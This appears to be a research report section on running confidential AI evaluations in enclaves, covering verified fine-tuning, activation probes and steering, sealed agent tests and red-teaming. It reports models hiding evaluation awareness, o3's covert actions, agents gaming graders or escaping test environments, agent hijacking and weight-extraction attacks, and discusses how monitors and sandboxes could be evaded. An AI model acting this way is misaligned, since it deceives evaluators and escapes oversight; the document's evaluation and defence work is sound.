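AFTUNE, a system by Jin and colleagues, lets a cloud company train on its ordinary GPUs and uses an enclave only to check the work afterwards. They designed it for customers who pay for fine-tuning but never see the weights. These customers cannot tell whether the company skipped half the training or used a cheaper model. An evaluator has a similar problem if the model owner does the fine-tuning, since weak training could make a dangerous model look harmless.

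The company first publishes a hash of the base model. AFTUNE divides the training run into blocks, each covering, for example, four layers over eight steps. For each block, the company saves the activations and gradients at its edges, and the weights and optimiser state at its start and end. The company gives the customer hashes of all this data, and the customer then chooses which blocks to check. An enclave loads each chosen block, verifies the hashes, repeats the calculation and reports whether the results match, apart from small rounding differences.

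The company could invent the data for a single block, but that data would also have to match the neighbouring blocks. Each group of layers takes the previous group's output as its input, and each group of steps starts from the weights that the previous group ended with. These links lead back to the published base model and to training examples that the customer hashed itself.

Because the enclave handles one block at a time, it needs little memory. Jin and colleagues used a processor-based enclave with 16 GB for models of up to 14 billion parameters. Recording the evidence slowed full fine-tuning of the two language models by 11–36%, depending on the block size, and adapter training by 13–17%. For an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 2,048 samples, a typical configuration produced 146 GB of records, and checking one block took 48 seconds. The full training run took 76 seconds, so checking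 every block in one enclave would take far longer than the training, though several enclaves can share the work.

Most customers would therefore check a sample. The table shows the calculated chance of catching various kinds of cheating in that configuration.

| What the company did | Blocks checked | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| Skipped half the training steps | 5% at random | 99.3% |
| Skipped a quarter of the steps | 5% at random | 87.3% |
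| Replaced 10% of the examples with harmful ones | 20% at random | 35.9% |
| Replaced 10% of the examples with harmful ones | 10% of the blocks that read the examples | 97.8% |
| Altered 10% of the weights at one step | 50% at random | 50.0% |

Undertraining, the most obvious way to weaken an elicitation test, is easy to catch. A brief change to a few weights is much harder to find, so an evaluator who suspects sabotage may have to check every block. A check of the affected block should reveal the tampering, because in separate experiments, successful tampering required changes to the weights far larger than normal rounding errors.

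With AFTUNE, the company receives the training examples in plain text, so the evaluation would not be double-blind. Jin and colleagues chose to train outside the enclave partly because they consider enclaves too small and slow for large models. In their comparison, training a small vision model took 211 seconds in a processor-based enclave and 6.8 seconds on an ordinary GPU, but that is little evidence of how confidential GPUs would perform. The measurements on eight B200s suggest that training inside an enclave is practical for models that fit on one machine.

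An evaluation of a larger model could combine the two approaches when the training material is not secret, as with the biology papers that Che and colleagues used. The owner could train all the weights on its usual cluster, and the evaluator could check the run with AFTUNE. The tuned model could then enter an enclave for the secret test, with a hash to show that it was the model AFTUNE had checked. This would avoid the 11.9 TB problem, but the owner would know what the model had trained on and could guess the subject of the test. AFTUNE would also have to work on models about fifty times larger than those Jin and colleagues have tried.

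## Can an evaluator inspect and steer a model's internals inside an enclave?

An evaluator can inspect and steer a model's internals inside an enclave, at least when the model is openly available. In 2026 Pour Demain ran GLM-5.1, a model with 744 billion parameters, in an enclave together with a tool that reads activations. The enclave slowed the work by about a third. Nobody has reported doing the same with a company's secret model. The owner of such a model would have to decide which internal numbers may leave the enclave, since they can reveal the model's architecture.

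### What the internals add to a test

As a model processes a token, each layer takes in a list of numbers, adds its own contribution and passes the list on. Interpretability researchers call this running list the residual stream. An evaluator can record it for two sets of prompts, such as obvious tests and realistic requests, and subtract one average from the other:

v = average of h on obvious tests − average of h on realistic requests

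Here h is the list at one layer, and v is a direction that separates the two sets. The product v · h is a simple probe. A high score on a new prompt suggests that the model is treating it as a test.

Steering uses the same direction to change the model's behaviour. The software replaces h with h + αv while the model runs, and a negative α weakens whatever v represents. If a model does worse on tasks it recognises as tests, weakening that recognition should raise its score.

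Input gradients help with the search for effective prompts. They show how a loss L would change with each number that represents a token. If e stands for the current token's numbers and e′ for those of a possible replacement, the swap would change the loss by roughly

(e′ − e) · ∂L/∂e

One backward pass through the model therefore lets the evaluator rank every token in the vocabulary as a possible replacement and then test only the most promising ones.

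The best evidence for reading a model's internals concerns evaluation awareness, the ability to tell a test from real use. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) cites Anthropic's analysis of Claude Mythos Preview, whose output mentioned being tested at a rate of 0.8%. Probes and a tool that translates activations into text found unspoken awareness at a rate of 6.5%. Another Anthropic method for translating activations gave 16%, so the estimate may depend heavily on the method or the tests. When Anthropic weakened the internal directions linked to evaluation awareness in Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.6, some kinds of misaligned behaviour increased.

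These results are about how a model behaves, so they are weaker evidence that using its internals brings out hidden abilities. In Taylor and colleagues' auditing game, probes gave mixed results. Apollo Research also tests models professionally and is arguing for access that it would use.

Some deeper tests don't need activations. Apollo Research and OpenAI edited the written reasoning of OpenAI's o3. Covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2% when they removed passages about being evaluated, and fell from 24.5% to 18.6% when they inserted such passages. An enclave could offer this kind of editing without a tool for reading internals.

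*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes outside access to model internals as "currently highly limited". The EU's Code of Practice counts activations, gradients and logits (the raw scores a model turns into probabilities) as part of adequate access for a company's in-house evaluators, where appropriate. Apollo Research wants outside evaluators to have access equivalent to what the company's own staff used.

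### Pour Demain's harness

Pour Demain's design gives the evaluator grey-box access, which covers some of the model's internals but not its weights. As McCann-Sayles and Verma describe it, the evaluator's program runs beside the model and can request four operations: recording activations, steering the model, computing input gradients and analysing expert routing. Expert routing occurs in models that split some layers into many sub-networks, called experts, and send each token through only a few of them. Access and export controls restrict and monitor the data that leaves the enclave.

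A steering test under such controls could run like this:

1. The evaluator uploads the two sets of contrasting prompts and the secret test.
2. The enclave runs the contrasting prompts, records the activations at an agreed layer and computes v.
3. It runs the test without steering, then with several values of α, and then with random directions of the same length as v. If a random direction raises the score just as much, the improvement has little to do with evaluation awareness.
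4. The enclave releases the score for each setting and erases v and the activations.

*Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* proposes a similar interface that exposes analytical signals but not raw parameters, along with a controlled route for exports. It describes the confidential hardware as ready for production, but the evaluation layer on top as still needing to be built and tested. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* likewise describes a gap between the secure auditing infrastructure that is possible and what anyone has implemented.

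Pour Demain's trial closes part of this gap. It used vllm-lens, an open-source tool from UK AISI, and demonstrated the access controls. But McCann-Sayles and Verma report no attempt to smuggle data past those controls. They work at Tinfoil, which sells the enclave platform that Pour Demain used.

The tool covers only part of the proposed harness. *vLLM-Lens* says that it reads and changes only the residual stream, so it doesn't offer input gradients or expert routing. It also returns raw activations to the program that requested them. In an enclave evaluation, that program would also have to run inside the enclave, with the release rule applied to its output.

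### Why reading activations is slow

A GPU gets its instructions from the main processor, and generating one token requires hundreds of instructions. vLLM, the open-source program that vllm-lens is built on, normally saves time with a feature called CUDA Graphs, which records the whole sequence of GPU instructions once and then replays it for each new token with a single command.

To copy out activations, vllm-lens attaches a piece of Python code, called a hook, to each layer it reads. The hooks run on the main processor, but a replayed recording contains only GPU operations, so the hooks would never run during a replay. The tool has to switch the recording off and have the main processor issue each GPU operation separately.

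An enclave slows these instructions down because they must be encrypted and passed through a shared staging area in memory. Zhu, Yin and colleagues (2024) found in *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* that traffic between the processor and the GPU was the bottleneck.

The measurements separate the cost of switching off graphs from the cost of confidential computing:

| Setup | Confidential computing off | Confidential computing on | Added time |
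|---|---|---|---|
| vLLM with graphs | 0.445 s | 0.494 s | 11% |
| vLLM without graphs | 1.589 s | 2.114 s | 33% |
| vllm-lens, without graphs | 1.567 s | 2.168 s | 38% |

These times seem to come from a second model, which McCann-Sayles and Verma do not name. They separately list slowdowns for GLM-5.1 of 6.7% with graphs and 33.4% with vllm-lens, on eight H200 GPUs. Their headline figure of 33–38% for GLM-5.1 therefore appears to combine results from both models.

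Most of the delay arises before confidential computing adds anything:

Switching off graphs: 1.589 / 0.445 ≈ 3.6 times as long

Adding the tool and confidential computing: 2.168 / 0.445 ≈ 4.9 times as long

Confidential computing accounts for 0.60 of the 1.72 extra seconds, or about a third. The hooks themselves add very little time. Switching off graphs, though, increases the time that confidential mode adds from 0.049 to 0.525 seconds.

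Verma and Drean (2026), in *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?*, timed the individual instructions. On a B300, a newer chip than the H200, issuing one took 7.4 microseconds normally and 26 in confidential mode. If a token needs 1,000 instructions, the difference comes to

1,000 × 18.6 microseconds = 18.6 milliseconds per token

With a recording, the processor incurs this delay once per token instead of 1,000 times. The actual delay can be shorter, because the processor can issue some instructions while the GPU works on earlier ones. On the H200's generation of chips, confidential mode only about doubled the time per instruction.

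The slowdown can also be much smaller than 3.6-fold. *vLLM-Lens* reports a test in which a 30-billion-parameter model generated 1,000 completions on one GPU while the tool recorded one layer. The run was only about 20% slower than with ordinary vLLM, probably because many requests shared each instruction.

Sharing also reduces the slowdown from confidential mode. Verma and Drean ran another large model, Kimi K2.6, on eight B300s with ordinary vLLM. Confidential mode added 118% to the time between tokens for a single short request, but 49% when the system handled 32 long requests together. Both figures are far above the 5–7% that McCann-Sayles and Verma give as typical. Newer chips and software explain part of the difference. Programs that NVIDIA had adapted to confidential mode lost as little as 1% of their performance. Verma and Drean also work at Tinfoil, but these results don't make its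 product look good.

An evaluator can therefore save a lot of time by sending test questions in large batches. McCann-Sayles and Verma also suggest excluding only the layers with hooks from the recording, so that the rest of the model runs at normal speed, but nobody had built this at the time.

Even the current tool is fast enough for many probe tests. In a test by its developers, vllm-lens took 5 minutes and 43 seconds to run three lie-detection probes on 371 samples with GLM-5, a model of almost the same size. Adding 38% for confidential computing would bring that to about eight minutes, less than a third of the time it took to get one job approved in the 2024 rehearsal. But the GLM-5 run used five machines, and encrypting the traffic between them could slow it further.

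Computing input gradients would need different software, because it requires a backward pass and vLLM normally runs a model only forwards. Training also includes a backward pass, so it is the nearest guide to the slowdown from confidential mode. In Verma and Drean's tests on eight GPUs, confidential mode reduced the speed of full training by 18–21% and of adapter training by 30–32%. Adapter training does less calculation per step, so the fixed overhead of confidential mode takes up a larger share of the time. Like adapter training, computing input gradients leaves the model's original weights unchanged, so its slowdown may be closer to the adapter figure.

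### What internal numbers reveal about the architecture

A single raw activation reveals the model's width, which is the number of values in it. Recordings from every layer reveal the number of layers, and a full routing log can reveal the number of experts.

Log-probabilities give the width away less directly. Carlini and colleagues described the attack in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024). A model's last step multiplies a list g, whose length is the width d, by a matrix W with one row for each token in the vocabulary. If an attacker collects the logits for many prompts and places them side by side as columns, the result is

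Z = WG

where the columns of G are the lists g for those prompts. However many prompts the attacker sends, Z can contain at most d independent columns, and every further column is a combination of earlier ones. The attacker counts the independent columns and has the width. This works because a model's width is smaller than its vocabulary. Log-probabilities differ from logits only by a constant for each prompt, which can raise the count by at most one.

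An export limit can prevent this. For a model with a width of 8,192, the attacker needs at least that many prompts and the scores for at least that many tokens on each:

8,192 × 8,192 × 2 bytes ≈ 134 MB

A million tokens of text carry at most 2.2 MB, so a limit of a few megabytes per session would allow long transcripts but be too small for this calculation.

Some exports reveal more together than separately. From the logits alone, the attacker can work out the matrix W only up to an unknown mixing of its columns. With the final activations G as well, the attacker can solve for W. With a vocabulary of 200,000, W has about 1.6 billion parameters, or 0.2% of a 744-billion-parameter model. That would be of little use to a thief who wants the whole model, but the owner would still have lost real weights. The owner should therefore review all of an evaluator's exports together.

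For public interfaces, Carlini and colleagues suggested removing the setting that lets customers raise or lower the chance of chosen tokens, or replacing it with a list of forbidden tokens. They also considered adding random numbers to g so that the model appears wider than it is. Inside an enclave, the evaluator's program can use the full probabilities and export only the result.

The steering interface can also leak the architecture. An evaluator that supplies its own direction v has to know how many entries to give it. If layer 80 works and layer 81 returns an error, the evaluator learns that the model has 80 layers. The harness could avoid both problems by computing v from the evaluator's prompts and accepting a relative depth, such as halfway through the model, instead of a layer number.

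### Raw activations, probe scores or statistics

OpenMined says only "bounded, signed results" should leave a deep evaluation, but the parties still have to choose the bound. The table compares four releases from a test with 1,000 transcripts of 1,000 tokens each, again for a model of width 8,192.

| What leaves | Amount of data | What the evaluator can do with it | Main risk to the owner |
|---|---|---|---|
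| Raw activations from one layer | 16.4 GB | Build and check new probes later | Reveals the width; large enough to hide parts of the weights |
| One probe score per token | 2 MB | See which words raise the score | Many probes together can rebuild the activations |
| One probe score per transcript | 4 kB | Rank transcripts and compare groups | Hidden code could fit 125 decryption keys |
| Six summary statistics | 24 bytes | Compare groups as a whole | Too small for one 256-bit key, but repeated runs add up |

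Raw activations from all 80 layers would total 1.3 TB, more than the 744 GB model file. They are convenient for research because the evaluator can test ideas it thinks of after the run. But the evaluator could do most of that work inside the enclave, spread over several jobs.

Probe scores are safer only if the owner limits the number of probes. An evaluator who can choose v freely could set one of its numbers to 1 and the others to 0, which would make the score a single raw activation. With 8,192 such probes, the evaluator would have the whole list. The owner could allow a few dozen probes per session, or have the enclave fit each one from example prompts.

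Summary statistics reveal the least about the model, but they also make a faulty probe hard to spot. An average can hide rare cases, so the six numbers should include a count of transcripts that score above a preset threshold. The evaluator also needs to read some of those transcripts to tell whether a high count reflects deception or a harmless habit such as double negatives. A sensible release would be the statistics plus the text of the 20 highest-scoring transcripts and 20 chosen at random. At 1,000 tokens each, these 40 could carry at most 88 kB of data, and the evaluator would receive no raw activations.

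## Can tests of AI agents with tools run inside an enclave?

An agent test could keep the model in an enclave and run the tools on the evaluator's own computers. For many tasks, this would need little more than the 2026 pilots had, because the machine running the model only has to receive and return text. The test is much harder to host if the evaluator isn't allowed to read the transcripts, because the tools then have to run in sealed hardware too, perhaps next to the weights. No published trial has tested a company's secret model as an agent with either setup.

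### Where data crosses a boundary

A language model only produces text, so it needs a scaffold to act on a computer. The two work in a loop:

1. The scaffold sends the model the task, a list of tools and a record of what has happened so far.
2. The model replies with a tool call, such as a command for a Linux terminal.
3. The scaffold passes the command to the sandbox, which runs it.
4. The sandbox returns the result, such as a list of files or an error message, and the scaffold adds it to the record.
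5. The loop repeats until the model submits an answer or runs out of tokens, and a grader then scores the outcome.

UK AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* describes the institute's testing framework, Inspect, which stays outside the sandbox and sends commands into it. The model runs elsewhere, often on its developer's servers. Data can cross a boundary at seven points.

| Crossing | What passes | Whose secrets it may contain |
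|---|---|---|
| Evaluator to sandbox, before the run | Task files, tools, copies of whole machines | Evaluator's |
| Scaffold to model | Task, instructions, earlier results | Evaluator's |
| Model to scaffold | Reasoning and tool calls | Both parties' |
| Scaffold to sandbox | Commands | Both parties' |
| Sandbox to scaffold | Results of commands | Evaluator's |
| Sandbox to the internet | Searches, downloads, messages | Both parties' |
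| Scaffold and grader to the parties, after the run | Scores, transcripts | Both parties' |

An enclave around the model protects only the model's part of this loop. In their survey of confidential computing for agents, *When Agents Handle Secrets*, Forough, Kogias and Haddadi (2026) warn that protecting one component does not automatically protect the others. They found no established framework that protects the whole chain.

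Approving all code before a run and using an allow-list to bar network functions don't work for agents either. An agent writes new commands during the test that nobody can review in advance, and a hacking test makes little sense if the agent can't open a network connection. Trask and colleagues also want remote login switched off in the enclave's operating system and its applications' outgoing messages removed or tightly limited. The parties therefore have to approve a boundary around the agent's code rather than the code itself.

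### Three layouts

The parties can run the model and the sandbox in one enclave, run them in separate enclaves joined by an encrypted channel, or run only the model in an enclave and leave the tools outside.

| | One enclave | Two enclaves | Tools outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model owner sees | The agreed result | The agreed result | Token counts, if the parties agree to share them |
| Evaluator sees | Whatever the release rule allows | Whatever the release rule allows | Every command and result as it happens |
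| Host sees | Running time and outside traffic | Also the timing and size of messages between the enclaves | Timing and size of messages to and from the model |
| Tasks that fit | Short coding tasks in a single container | Tasks with several machines whose transcripts must stay sealed | Anything the evaluator can already run |
| What the parties must approve | Scaffold, grader, sandbox and the barrier around it | The software in both enclaves and the channel between them | Token limit, use of the transcripts, safety of the evaluator's sandbox |

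The choice between these layouts depends largely on the release rule. If the evaluator may read the complete transcripts, as AVERI could in Google's pilot, there is little reason to put the tools in an enclave. The task files and grader are the evaluator's secrets and are safest on its own machines. If only a score may leave, for example because a helpful-only model might write working exploits, the sandbox has to be sealed as well.

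If the tools run outside the enclave, the scaffold can also run on the evaluator's machine, and the model's enclave then handles an agent test as a long series of prompts. Agent tests without enclaves already work this way. For example, the software package *Inspect Sandboxes* runs each sandbox at a cloud provider while the Inspect program runs on the evaluator's computer. An enclave test would add attestation and encryption to the connection with the model. The evaluator still sends the task and every tool result into the enclave, so the evaluator remains exposed to weaknesses in the host's hardware. The model's owner has to trust the evaluator to contain an agent that may be dangerous.

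The parties could instead keep the scaffold in the model's enclave and let only the tool calls out. The evaluator would not receive the model's written reasoning, so the transcripts would be less useful for training an imitation of the model. But the evaluator would also have a harder time finding out why an attempt failed, and the owner would have to let the evaluator's scaffold run in the same enclave as the weights.

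The two-enclave layout keeps the model's commands away from the machine that holds the weights. Before the run, each enclave checks that the other's attestation report is valid and fresh. They then exchange encrypted messages that neither the host nor the two parties can read. Forough and colleagues sketch a similar arrangement for several agents in separate enclaves, but only as a concept. The host can still count the messages, and a long pause may reveal that the agent has started a slow command. Sending messages of a fixed size at fixed intervals would hide these patterns but slow the test.

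For the one-enclave layout, Bodea, Misono and colleagues (2025), in *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud*, built the closest prototype, a system called Omega. It runs a model and several agents in one confidential virtual machine with an H100 GPU. AMD's processors can divide such a machine into privilege levels, and Omega's design uses three:

- a small monitor at the most privileged level, which controls what the lower levels can access;
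- the control software below it, which starts the agents and checks their requests;
- the agents and the model server at the bottom, each in its own part of memory.

The agents have no direct access to the network. When an agent calls a tool, the control software checks the call against a written policy, which can restrict the tool, its arguments and the number of calls. The agent cannot change the policy, because the check runs outside its part of the machine.

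Omega's tools are outside services, so an evaluator would still have to add a sandbox for commands the model writes. The prototype also ran without the privilege levels. Bodea and colleagues estimated from a separate measurement that switching between levels would add at most 0.03% to the running time, but they did not test whether the barrier between levels would hold. Each turn in the prototype took 36% longer on average than with agents in ordinary containers and an unprotected GPU. The experiment used an 8-billion-parameter model on web tasks of up to 31 turns, so it provides little evidence about large models or very long tasks.

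### A simulated company network

The Last Ones, UK AISI's simulated attack on a company network, is a demanding case for all three layouts. UK AISI and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) describe it in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The network has about 20 machines in four subnets, and the path to the goal has 32 steps. Agents get ten attempts with up to 100 million tokens each, and they use Kali Linux, an operating system that comes with security-testing tools.

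| What the test needs | One enclave | Two enclaves | Tools outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model on GPUs | Shared enclave | Model enclave | Model enclave |
| Scaffold that runs the loop and shortens the record | Shared enclave, away from the agent's commands | Either enclave | Evaluator's computer |
| Machine with Kali Linux | Inner sandbox | Sandbox enclave | Evaluator's sandbox |
| About 20 target machines in four subnets | Inner virtual machines or containers | A group of confidential machines without GPUs | Evaluator's existing virtual machines |
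| Program that records progress through the 32 steps | Outside the inner sandbox | Sandbox enclave, out of the agent's reach | Evaluator's computer |

Leaving the tools outside fits this test best, because the evaluator can keep the network it has already built. The limit of 100 million tokens makes the amount of text look larger than it is, since it counts input as well as output and the model reads the record again on every turn. McFadyen and colleagues had their scaffold summarise the record once it passed 130,000 tokens in their main experiments. Suppose that the model reads half that amount on an average turn and writes 1,000 tokens:

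100,000,000 / (65,000 + 1,000) ≈ 1,500 turns

1,500 × 1,000 = 1.5 million tokens written

1.5 million × 17.6 bits ≈ 3.3 MB

At most 3.3 MB would then leave the model's enclave in one attempt, or 33 MB in ten. This is far too little for the weights, even compressed, but more than enough for a decryption key.

The target machines are the main obstacle to using a single enclave. UK AISI recommends containers for getting started and offers virtual machines for high-risk tests. Containers on one computer share the core of its operating system, the kernel, so an agent that exploits a flaw in the kernel may be able to reach everything else on that computer. In a shared enclave, that could include the model's weights and the grader. The enclave's encryption would not prevent this, because software inside the enclave handles decrypted data.

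UK AISI's virtual-machine sandbox runs its machines in Proxmox, a virtualisation program. If the enclave is itself a virtual machine, Proxmox would have to run these machines inside it. Proxmox normally uses processor features to do this, but confidential virtual machines generally do not offer those features to the software inside them. Software emulation can replace the features but is much slower. AMD's privilege levels provide some separation, but there are too few to give each of 20 machines its own.

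Running each target in its own confidential virtual machine avoids the nesting. Bodea and colleagues measured a start-up time of about 18 seconds for such a machine, so starting 20 one after another would take about six minutes. Assuming 4 GB of memory per machine, a 20-machine network would need 80 GB, and ten copies for simultaneous attempts would need 800 GB. Traffic between the machines would pass through the host's network, where memory encryption does not protect it. A simulated office may well use unencrypted connections, so the evaluator would have to add an encrypted tunnel to keep the host from reading the traffic.

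The test network may also have to grow. UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* announces future ranges with active monitoring and real-time incident response, which the range The Last Ones lacks. Software that defends the network would need its own machines, protected from the agent.

If an enclave can't hold the whole test, the evaluator could miss abilities that rarely appear. Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, completed the network in one of its ten attempts. If its true success rate is 10%, five attempts would all fail 59% of the time, and ten would all fail 35%. Even without an enclave, UK AISI and CAISI ran only some of their cyber tests on Kimi K3 because of how it was hosted.

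### Runs that take most of a day

One attempt at The Last Ones could keep a large model's GPUs busy for most of a day. If the model writes 50 tokens per second without confidential mode, 1.5 million tokens take 8.3 hours. In Verma and Drean's tests of Kimi K2.6, confidential mode increased the time per token by 49% to 118%, which would raise the total to about 12 to 18 hours. If each tool call takes another 10 seconds, the 1,500 calls add about four hours. The GPUs would be idle during those calls unless they worked on other attempts, so it makes sense to run several attempts at once.

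A cloud provider may not guarantee a confidential GPU for that long. According to Google Cloud's *Create a Confidential VM instance with GPU*, Google offers confidential H100 machines only as spot capacity, which it can take back at short notice, or as flex-start capacity, for which customers wait until a machine is free. Customers can't reserve these machines in advance, according to Google Cloud's *Supported configurations*. Google also can't move a running machine to other hardware or connect its confidential GPU machines in a cluster. The H100 type, which the 2026 pilot used, has one GPU, so a model that needs eight would have to run elsewhere.

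If the provider had a 2% chance of taking back the machine in any hour, a third of 20-hour attempts would not finish. The evaluator should repeat interrupted attempts instead of counting them as failures. McFadyen and colleagues likewise repeated runs in which a single model call exceeded their 90-minute limit.

Recovering from an interruption is easiest when the tools run outside the enclave. The evaluator's computer stores the conversation, and the simulated network keeps running while the model restarts in a new enclave. If everything runs in one enclave, an interruption erases the memory of both the model server and the target machines. To make recovery possible, the software would have to save encrypted copies of all the machines at regular intervals, using a key that remains available after the enclave shuts down. The parties could split this key between them, as they could with the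 key for training checkpoints.

### What a closed network prevents and what it costs

A test can't stay fully secret if the agent has free internet access. If the agent searches for the name of an unusual software flaw, the search engine's operator learns part of the question. The agent could also paste a task file into a public website. Blocking network access prevents both leaks and also stops hidden code from sending out the model's weights.

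It also stops some forms of cheating. For *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, Hamin and Edelman searched CAISI's old test records for cases where an agent had exploited a gap between what a task was meant to measure and how it was built. In Cybench, a set of public hacking exercises, agents had found published solutions on the internet. CAISI found three such cases with GPT-5 and one with o3. In SWE-bench Verified, which asks agents to fix bugs in real software, o3 had looked up later versions of the code that already contained the fix. CAISI had left the internet open so that agents could install software they needed.

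However, these lookups were rare, and other kinds of cheating don't need the internet. Hamin and Edelman found cheating that led to a successful solution in 0.3% of records for Cybench and 0.1% for code lookups in SWE-bench Verified. The highest share was 4.8%, in a test where agents had to exploit a known software flaw. Some overloaded the target server instead, and the grader accepted this as success. In another case, agents found a Cybench answer that someone had accidentally left in a configuration file. These percentages are lower bounds because the search tool may have missed some cases.

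An unpublished test has no solutions online, so closing the network prevents less cheating than it would with Cybench. The evaluator still has to check for faulty graders and forgotten files. CAISI had a language model search the transcripts for these problems and people confirm what it found. If transcripts cannot leave the enclave, the search has to run inside, and nobody can check its findings against the full record.

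The main drawback of a closed network is that the agent can't look up a manual, download a program or use an online service when a plan fails, as a real attacker could. How much this matters depends on the subject. In OpenAI's worst-case tests of gpt-oss, browsing accounted for part of the improvement in biology but helped very little in cybersecurity. A closed network therefore seems a bigger problem for tests that depend on finding scientific literature than for The Last Ones, which takes place in a simulated network.

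Evaluators can copy parts of the internet into the sandbox before the test. A local copy of a software library from before the fault was repaired would let an agent install what it needs without finding the repair. Saved web pages and imitations of online services could replace some live research. But UK AISI notes that it is hard to predict which tools a model will need, so a prepared collection will always have gaps. To estimate the effect of these gaps, the evaluator could run public tasks once with the prepared collection and once with the live internet, then report the difference beside the result of the secret test.

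A closed network also limits the damage if an agent does something nobody intended. In 2026, AI agents being tested broke into the systems of organisations outside their test environments.

### Would tampering stop the test?

Attestation alone probably would not halt a model that tampers with its weights, scaffold or sandbox, because the enclave measures software only as it loads. Trask and colleagues suggest that it would.

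To stop the run, the enclave would need a second mechanism, out of the agent's reach, that measures the software again and shuts the machine down if anything has changed. How well this works depends on what the agent tampers with.

- The scaffold should stay the same during a run, so a monitor can compare its code with the approved version. It is safer still to make that code read-only for the agent. The scaffold's data is harder to check because it changes on every turn.
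- The weights should also stay the same, except in fine-tuning, but they are slow to measure. Bodea and colleagues report 15.6 seconds for a model, apparently the one with 8 billion parameters. At one byte per parameter and the same speed, 744 GB would take about 24 minutes. Checking the stored file would not be enough, because the copy in use is in GPU memory.
- The sandbox is supposed to change. The agent writes files, installs programs and may take control of simulated machines, so a rule that the hash must match would end the test at the first command.

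*Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) describes the design that comes closest to a repeated check. Just before each request reaches the model, software compares the model, the tools and a hash of the system prompt with approved values, and refuses the request if anything differs. The researchers tried this only in a simulation, where the checks ran in the same process as the rest of the system and produced no signed reports. An agent that gained control of that process could presumably change the checks. Omega doesn't solve this problem, because Bodea and colleagues assume that a component stays trustworthy once it has passed its check.

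Even a perfect monitor of this kind would miss an agent that escapes through a flaw in the approved sandbox without changing any code, because every program would still match its hash. In CAISI's tests, the agents that fooled the grader by overloading a server did not need to alter the grader.

### Keeping outsiders out and keeping an agent in

An enclave protects what is inside it from the machine's operator. Bodea and colleagues call this "reverse sandboxing", because a sandbox protects the outside world from what is inside. They note that confidential machines and GPUs "cannot directly control agent behavior".

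UK AISI sorts the controls on an agent into three kinds: limits on its tools, barriers between the sandbox and the host computer, and limits on its network access. An enclave doesn't determine which tools the agent has or which connections it may open. Because an enclave is a separate virtual machine, it may make the host harder for an agent to attack, but the same is true of an ordinary virtual machine. An agent test in an enclave therefore still needs all three controls.

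The host can restrict an agent's network access without reading any secrets. It carries the enclave's network traffic, so a firewall outside the enclave can block every connection except the few that the parties have approved. An agent that takes over the whole enclave cannot change that firewall. But if an approved connection is encrypted, the host can't tell whether it carries test results or an attack, so the computer at the other end has to check what it receives.

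Secrecy also makes it harder for people to supervise the agent. In an ordinary test, staff can watch the commands and stop the run when the agent goes beyond its task. They can still do this if the tools run outside the enclave, because the evaluator sees each command before the sandbox runs it. In a fully sealed layout, the party that launched the enclave can switch it off but can't see the commands that would show when to do so. The UK government's *Secure AI infrastructure* (2026), a call for information, names compromise by autonomous agents as a threat and lists attestation of agent components and monitoring of whole AI systems as possible areas of research.

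Until such tools exist, a sealed agent test needs an automatic monitor that both parties have approved. It could check each command against a policy, as Omega does, and end the run if the agent tries to reach an address outside the test network. It could also release a short code for the reason, such as "forbidden connection" or "token limit reached", so that the evaluator would know whether the attempt had failed or the monitor had stopped it. With eight possible reasons, the code would carry only three bits.

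## Can people red-team a model inside an enclave?

People could red-team a model inside an enclave by chatting with it over an encrypted connection, which takes little technology beyond what companies already offer. The harder problem is that the model owner could no longer see what the testers were doing, so it would have trouble telling whether someone was misusing the model and would learn about weaknesses only if the testers reported them. None of the published enclave trials included a live session of this kind.

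### Reading an answer and changing course

A red-teamer reads each answer, guesses why the model gave it and writes the next message to test that guess, whereas a fixed test uses the same questions whatever the model answers. For example, if the model refuses to write an attack program but will review one, the red-teamer may paste in a half-finished program and ask for corrections.

Inie, Stray and Derczynski (2023), in *Summon a Demon and Bind It*, interviewed 28 people who red-teamed models in the months after ChatGPT appeared. They describe red-teaming as a manual search for a model's limits that depends heavily on teamwork, and they catalogue 35 techniques. After the first interview, they prioritized live demonstrations because concrete examples made the conversations much more productive. Those techniques are now old, but practitioners still find that a single prompt can miss a problem.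 Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, interviewed 22 people who design or evaluate red-teaming datasets and concluded that risks also arise over several turns and across languages.

CAISI's tests of ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user, show that changing course can matter a lot. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that the testers found two security flaws but at first thought the product's other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker. They then combined the flaws with an attack that hijacks the agent. The combination worked about half the time and could have let an attacker control the agent's computer remotely and impersonate the user on other websites. Testers limited to a prepared list of prompts would probably have stopped at the first conclusion.

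### A session through an encrypted connection

A red-team session could run like this:

1. The model owner's key service and the tester's computer each check the attestation report, as they would before a fixed test. Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* describes both checks, and Hazy Research's *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025) describes a working prototype of the tester's, which covers the processor and the GPU.
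2. The tester types a message and sends it encrypted. The model answers inside the enclave, and the reply travels back encrypted.
3. The tester reads the reply and decides what to ask next.
4. At the end, both computers destroy the session keys. The enclave deletes the conversation unless the parties have agreed to keep a sealed copy.

The AI company Cohere documents an encrypted service for its own models, which users connect to in much the same way. For an evaluation, the parties would also have to approve the whole session in advance, because waiting for approval after every message would make conversation impossible.

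Confidential computing should not slow the tester down much. In the worst case that Verma and Drean measured, it more than doubled the time between tokens. With that slowdown, a model that normally writes 50 tokens per second would still write about 23, while someone reading 250 words a minute reads only five or six.

Testers have to read the model's replies outside the enclave, so the release rule can limit only how much text leaves and where it goes. The owner could reasonably cap the amount at what the testers can read, which wouldn't hinder anyone who works by hand. Ten testers reading for six hours a day over 20 working days would get through about 24 million tokens. By the earlier calculation for text, these could carry at most 53 MB, about one part in 14,000 of a 744 GB model. Automated attack tools would need a separate allowance.

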